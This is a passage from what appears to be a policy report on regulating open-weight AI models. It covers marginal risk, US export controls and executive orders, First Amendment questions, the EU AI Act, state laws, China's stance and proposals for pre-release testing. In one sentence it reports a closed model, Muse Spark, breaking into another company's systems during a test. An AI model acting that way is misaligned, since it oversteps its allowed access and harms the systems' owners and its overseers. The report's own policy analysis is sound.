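Z.ai, Amodei, UK AISI and the signatories all said that a published model cannot be recalled, but they drew different conclusions from this. The signatories wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but an open-weight model cannot be withdrawn after its harms are demonstrated.

This is a strong argument for testing before release and for delays like Z.ai's. How long a delay should be is less clear. Z.ai's two-week delay gave security firms time to try GLM-5.3, but organisations often take much longer to install fixes. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about four months before GLM-5.3, which gave the defenders it chose a longer head start than Z.ai's testing period.

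The risk from an open-weight release can shrink over time, even though the release is permanent. As defenders fix the flaws that GLM-5.3 can find, an unchanged copy becomes less useful to attackers, except against systems that nobody updates. Knowledge of how to make a biological weapon would not lose its value in this way.

Amodei's main fear was a model trained in secret and given only to China's army and its Ministry of State Security, which he argued might be the most dangerous kind. Banning open weights would not prevent that. A secret model would give one government an advantage that its rivals could not examine or copy, whereas CAISI could download GLM-5.3 and test it.

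The argument is sound but incomplete. Amodei offered no evidence that such a model exists, and published models can also serve the same army, as the Chinese procurement notices for DeepSeek and Qwen showed. Nor would a secret military model make a public one any safer. An army with a secret model mainly endangers rival states and its own population, while a public model is also available to a gang that wants to extort money from a hospital. Amodei therefore treats them as separate problems, with chip controls mainly for secret military models and compulsory tests for public ones.

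### Why the dispute was about hacking and biology

Disinformation and fraud, the most common worries about earlier releases, hardly came up in the dispute. Neither the July letter, which discusses cyberattacks, nor Amodei's statement mentions them. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) named cyber and biological capabilities when it summarised the danger of removing safeguards.

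Marginal risk explains part of this. Older models could already write fake news and scam emails, so K3 added little risk there. Hacking was different because open models had only just become good at it. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score in two months.

Hacking is also easier to measure than persuasion. Testers can tell within hours whether an attack on a test network succeeded, while persuasion experiments are slow and expensive. CAISI and UK AISI could therefore publish results on K3 a week after Moonshot announced it. Officials who want to justify a restriction and companies that want to resist one will naturally argue about the risks that have been measured.

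Who the victims were probably mattered too. Cyberattacks hit companies such as Hugging Face and Microsoft, which signed the letter, and the governments that were considering a ban. People who lose their savings to voice-cloning scams had no comparable role in the dispute. Their losses also didn't fit an argument about competition with China, since a gang can commit fraud with a model from any country.

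Propaganda may have received too little attention as a result. Iran and China ran influence campaigns with altered Chinese open-weight models, using agents that opened and managed fake accounts. This work requires persistence over long tasks as well as fluent writing, and Moonshot and Z.ai both advertised such persistence in their new models. CAISI, UK AISI and Anthropic assessed how well K3 and GLM-5.3 could break into computers, but not whether they could run a network of fake accounts.

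## What the law says about releasing weights

As of early December 2026, the general AI laws of the United States and the European Union do not require developers to get permission before publishing a model's weights. Some developers must test their models or disclose risks, usually depending on how much computing went into the model, how much the company earns, or whether the model could help with weapons or hacking. Disinformation and fraud seldom trigger these duties, and military use almost never does.

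### The American decision to monitor

In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Joe Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, for advice on models with public weights. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, came out in July 2024 and advised against restrictions for now.

The NTIA weighed marginal risk against benefits such as cheaper research and more competition. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions, but also too little to rule them out for future models. It therefore recommended that the government collect evidence, decide in advance which findings would be alarming, and be ready to act on them. That evidence would include how quickly open models catch up with closed ones.

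The weakness of this approach is that a published model can't be recalled once there is evidence that it is dangerous. Monitoring works best if a danger appears in closed models several months before open models reach the same level.

Biden's order dealt mainly with models that could evade human control or help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out powerful cyberattacks. The NTIA also discussed political deepfakes and sexual images made without consent, but the order's definition of a dual-use model did not include these.

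President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but federal policy became, if anything, more favourable to open weights. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, introduced by senior Trump officials Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, let developers choose between open and closed release. It encouraged open models, partly because the United States could gain influence if the rest of the world built on its models. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

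### Why export controls leave out published models

Export controls require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The main American rules exclude most information and software that anyone can obtain, including from a public website. Requiring a licence to send foreigners something they can already download would achieve little, and requiring a licence to publish it would raise questions about free speech.

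The rules still cover some published material, such as certain encryption software and ready-to-use files for 3D printing a gun. The government could try to cover published weights in the same way, but in January 2025 it chose not to.

That month the Biden administration issued a rule on the export of advanced chips and, for the first time, model weights. It covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and excluded published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* objects that this left most open development outside a system meant to slow China's progress. The Commerce Department believed that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks at the time, and it knew of no open model above the threshold.

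The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one. If the best open model had taken 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train, a company would not have needed a licence to export a closed model that had taken 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, since foreigners could already download something better. This exemption wrote the idea of marginal risk into law. Its weakness was a moving baseline, since each powerful open release would have loosened the controls on closed models too.

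The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote in 2026 that a replacement was expected.

The export controls that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline were a separate measure. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to the models, even one living in the United States. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lawyers have questioned whether using a model on an American company's computers is an export at all. Lawfare noted that Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as available across borders.

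The order worked within hours because Anthropic controlled the computers. An equivalent order to Z.ai would not have affected copies that people had already downloaded. The Entity List, the American register of foreign companies that need special permission to receive US technology, does not prevent listed companies from publishing either. The Commerce Department added Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025, and the company has released several leading models since. The listing can make it harder for Z.ai to buy chips, which may delay its later models.

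### The executive order of June 2026

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary review of advanced models. Government agencies were to develop secret tests of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says this part does not authorise compulsory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models.

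The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, but the framework that followed does. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that people briefed on the unpublished document in August said it covered only closed models and explicitly did not restrict open ones after release. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials told companies they were considering whether to extend the framework to open models.

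The exclusion is hard to justify on grounds of risk. If a closed model's hacking ability warrants 30 days of government testing, the same ability in an open model warrants at least as much, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

The word "voluntary" may also be misleading. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that companies cooperate because they fear export controls or other penalties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. It describes the administration's approach as a de facto licensing system.

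A model is "covered" based on its hacking ability, so the ability to produce propaganda would not qualify it. The order tells prosecutors to prioritize laws against identity theft and wire fraud, but only when someone used AI while illegally accessing a computer. Cloning a relative's voice to ask for money is still a crime, but it falls outside that priority unless the criminals also broke into a computer.

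### Whether weights are speech

Any American law that required permission to publish weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, sued over export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program online. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999 but later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read.

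*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights differ from source code because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights mostly serve as instructions for a machine. Lawfare has also published the opposite view, that language models are models of human expression and therefore have a claim to the strongest protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* accepts that some AI laws could be unconstitutional but denies that a chatbot's answers are messages from one human to another. A chatbot can, for instance, name a favourite Beatle whom nobody at the company that made it would have picked.

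Rozenshtein's distinction seems right for most downloads, since hardly anyone downloads weights to learn what their author thinks. It is less convincing for researchers who publish weights so that others can study them. Even if weights are not speech, a licensing system might still be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, yet they would class a restriction on open release as a prior restraint, a government ban that takes effect before publication and that American courts are very reluctant to allow.

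Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, suggests building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to settle the question. One model is a 1965 film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court if it wanted to stop a film, and prove its case there. An AI regulator under such rules could still block a model that helps people attack power stations if it had good evidence.

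A law restricting the release of weights would also be easier to defend if it were aimed at what a model can do to computers rather than at the political opinions it might express. American law punishes fraud but protects many political falsehoods, so disinformation is the weakest legal ground for such a law.

### The European Union's exemption and its limits

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models made available in the EU, wherever the developer is based. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) points out that posting a model on Hugging Face can count as making it available. Open models are exempt from some of the Act's duties unless they pose "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU.

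| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for regulators and for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction, security and reports of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

De Gregorio complained in May 2025 that the exemption was ambiguous. If "open source" required publishing the training data, most open-weight models would not qualify, and if it meant only open weights, risky models might escape scrutiny. Under European Commission guidelines from that July, developers can keep the training data private, but they must publish the weights and basic information about the model, and the licence must let anyone use, change and share the model for free. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify, because large hosting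 companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens took roughly 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>, a fourteenth of the threshold, by the rule of six calculations per parameter per token. The systemic-risk rules were never meant to cover this model, which CopyCop may be using. DeepSeek V3 is a harder case for the threshold because it was among the best open models of its time, yet its training took only about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, a third of the threshold. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each one. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

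The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, covers disinformation for models above the threshold. It lists "harmful manipulation" among four risks that developers should assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It has no separate category for fraud. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that the code acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release, and asks developers to focus on safeguards and documentation beforehand.

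These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Developers of models released earlier have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments that EU negotiators agreed on in May 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

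Since August 2026 the law has also required people who publish deepfakes to label them. The same applies to AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Companies that offer generators must add machine-readable marks to the output, and the amendments gave them until 2 December 2026 to comply for generators already on the market. Open systems are not exempt, although users who run a model themselves can remove the marks.

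The labelling duty would apply to CopyCop's fake German newspapers even though their operators are in Moscow, because the Act covers AI output used in the EU. But a covert network will not label its forgeries, and the EU can't easily fine it. The duty mainly affects advertisers, campaigns and publishers with a reputation or assets in Europe.

The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army that turns a published general-purpose model into a targeting system therefore has no duties under the Act, but the model's developer still has the ordinary ones because most of the model's users are civilians.

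### California, New York and Illinois

The main American laws on frontier models come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, but most of its duties apply only to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. All developers covered by the law must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

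SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Under the law, a developer deploys a model by making it available to others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing the weights. A company can still release a risky model if it describes the risks honestly and follows its own plan.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar revenue threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state later amended it to follow California's approach. Illinois's law takes effect on the same day and is the first to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors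 can check how a developer tested a model before release, but they can't see what people do with it on their own computers.

California law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also arise in one of the ways the law lists, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. The list includes theft by deception, but only if the model acts largely on its own. The Arup fraud would not qualify, because people ran it and it took only about $25 million. The FBI linked $893 million in losses to AI in 2025, which would fall below the $1 billion threshold even if it had all come from one incident.

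Propaganda is not on the list. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, including most American military use. Developers need not count risks from information that is already public in much the same form.

The state laws face a free-speech challenge, because forcing a company to publish information can violate its First Amendment rights. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes California as an early test case. Congress could also override the state laws. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would have done so temporarily, according to the law firm Pillsbury. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September combined such an override with a federal power to block unsafe models.

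### China's unsettled balance

In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging "open source and openness" in AI and for keeping the technology secure and controllable. Webster reads this as an unresolved tension. The government could stop any Chinese company from publishing weights, by legal means or otherwise, so its silence about Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 implies that it found their risks acceptable.

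Beijing has reasons to tolerate open models. They bring Chinese companies customers, investors and talent, and put pressure on American competitors' prices. They also help companies that are short of chips, because foreign users run the models on their own machines.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end this tolerance, though foreign commentators often predict it will. Anyone who wants to reach a large audience in China has to pass identity checks on closely monitored platforms, and Chinese developers train political limits into the models. A group that removed those limits would still have to get its message past the censors. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to end the tolerance.

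In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would include open-weight models. China has used such powers before. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. But releases continued after the July report, so any restriction would be a change of course. In August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 even though it had warned about the model's hacking ability.

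China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, whether the underlying model is open or closed. Özcan and colleagues say they mostly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights. A chatbot that spread political rumours in China would break them. The rules offer little protection to people abroad. For example, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement described running DeepSeek and Qwen in a covert campaign against foreign critics. There is no sign that the Chinese army's use of open models worries the government, though it might object if rival armies began to benefit from them.

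### Tiered release and compulsory tests

Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only as far as they can show it is safe, and argue that waiting for proof of harm could be a serious mistake. Concordia AI and Z.ai later proposed a similar approach in their framework.

The difficulty is deciding who judges the evidence. Özcan and colleagues themselves observe that one company is free to publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Meta released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. As long as tiers are voluntary, a model that other developers would withhold can still become public if one developer capable of building it chooses to release it.

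They also want the rules to distinguish advanced models from small ones. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, the largest was about 400 times the size of the smallest. Such a distinction would leave propagandists and fraudsters with plenty of models, but blocking one more small model would prevent very little.

De Gregorio proposes publishing most of a model and keeping the parts useful for hacking behind a licence. He admits that this is technically challenging. Separating out the parts useful for persuasion would be even harder.

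Compulsory testing would remove the developer's discretion if the tester had enough power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal to make the government's testing centre, CAISI, evaluate models before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not have blocked a model, and the developer could have released it if the tests were not finished by a deadline. If CAISI had been understaffed, the requirement would therefore have done little more than delay releases.

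Three newer bills in Congress go further. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compulsory safety standards; possible limits on how fast abilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before every release of an advanced model |
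| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

None of these bills has passed. Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost immediately. Leading open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to eight months, so in 18 months they could be well beyond today's best closed models.

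MacCarthy argues that such tests should cover open models too. Meta had announced that it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the successor to a closed model that had broken into another company's systems during a test. It would be odd if deciding to publish the weights excused Meta from testing. One objection is that attackers will remove the safeguards, so testing the official version proves little. MacCarthy replies that users can strip safeguards from closed models too. A better reply is that testers can remove the safeguards first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and assess the model without them.

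Another objection to compulsory reviews is their cost. *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, in The Decoder, notes that they favour large, rich companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. Limiting the reviews to the most capable models would spare small developers, but not the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot.

### Controls on hosting and chips

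MacCarthy would enforce a power to block open models by banning any model that failed its tests from sites such as Hugging Face and from the large cloud companies. Some people would still find copies, but MacCarthy compares the ban to laws against guns and child sexual abuse material, which governments keep even though criminals break them. Ordinary companies would stop using the model, and others would have to look for it on the dark web.

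Such a ban would hinder criminals most when a model, like Kimi K3, is too large for them to run themselves. It would do little about the small models that are good enough for propaganda and fraud, because a small Llama model fits on a laptop and one copy is enough to start sharing it again.

Just Security expects export controls on open models to be porous, and recommends choosing how to release each model according to its risks. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends dropping export controls that fail and relying more on the companies that provide access to models. Khawam is more hopeful about export controls, but thinks they can work only at the right chokepoints.

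Chips are one possible point of control because, unlike model weights, they can't be downloaded. Chip controls can slow the training of the next large model and limit how many copies of it an army can run. Of these proposals, only chip controls directly address military use by a rival state. They don't affect existing models that run on ordinary computers.

### Rules on harmful uses

The alternative is to punish people for what they do with a model, whichever model they use. After the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that existing limits on automated calls covered cloned voices. It later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. The result would have been the same if Kramer had used an open model. But punishment can be uncertain. A jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in 2025.

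Such laws suit fraud best, because fraud is illegal almost everywhere, its victims can report it, and banks and telephone companies can help stop it. The main obstacle, whether or not the gangs use AI, is that many of them work from countries where the victims' police have no power.

Disinformation is harder to outlaw. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a Californian law against deceptive AI-made election material because it violated free speech. Governments can still act against foreign agents, hidden funding and forged identities, as the US Treasury did when it sanctioned the organisation behind the CopyCop network. The Treasury did not have to prove which model the network used. CopyCop kept setting up new sites after the sanctions.

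Rules on use restrain armies least, because the government that would have to enforce them is usually the user. Meta's licence did not stop Chinese military researchers from using its models. A binding limit would have to come from a treaty between states. The closest thing to an international position on open models is a much weaker declaration from a summit in Paris in February 2025. Its 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI for the public, but it did not address the particular risks of advanced models. The United States and Britain did not sign it.
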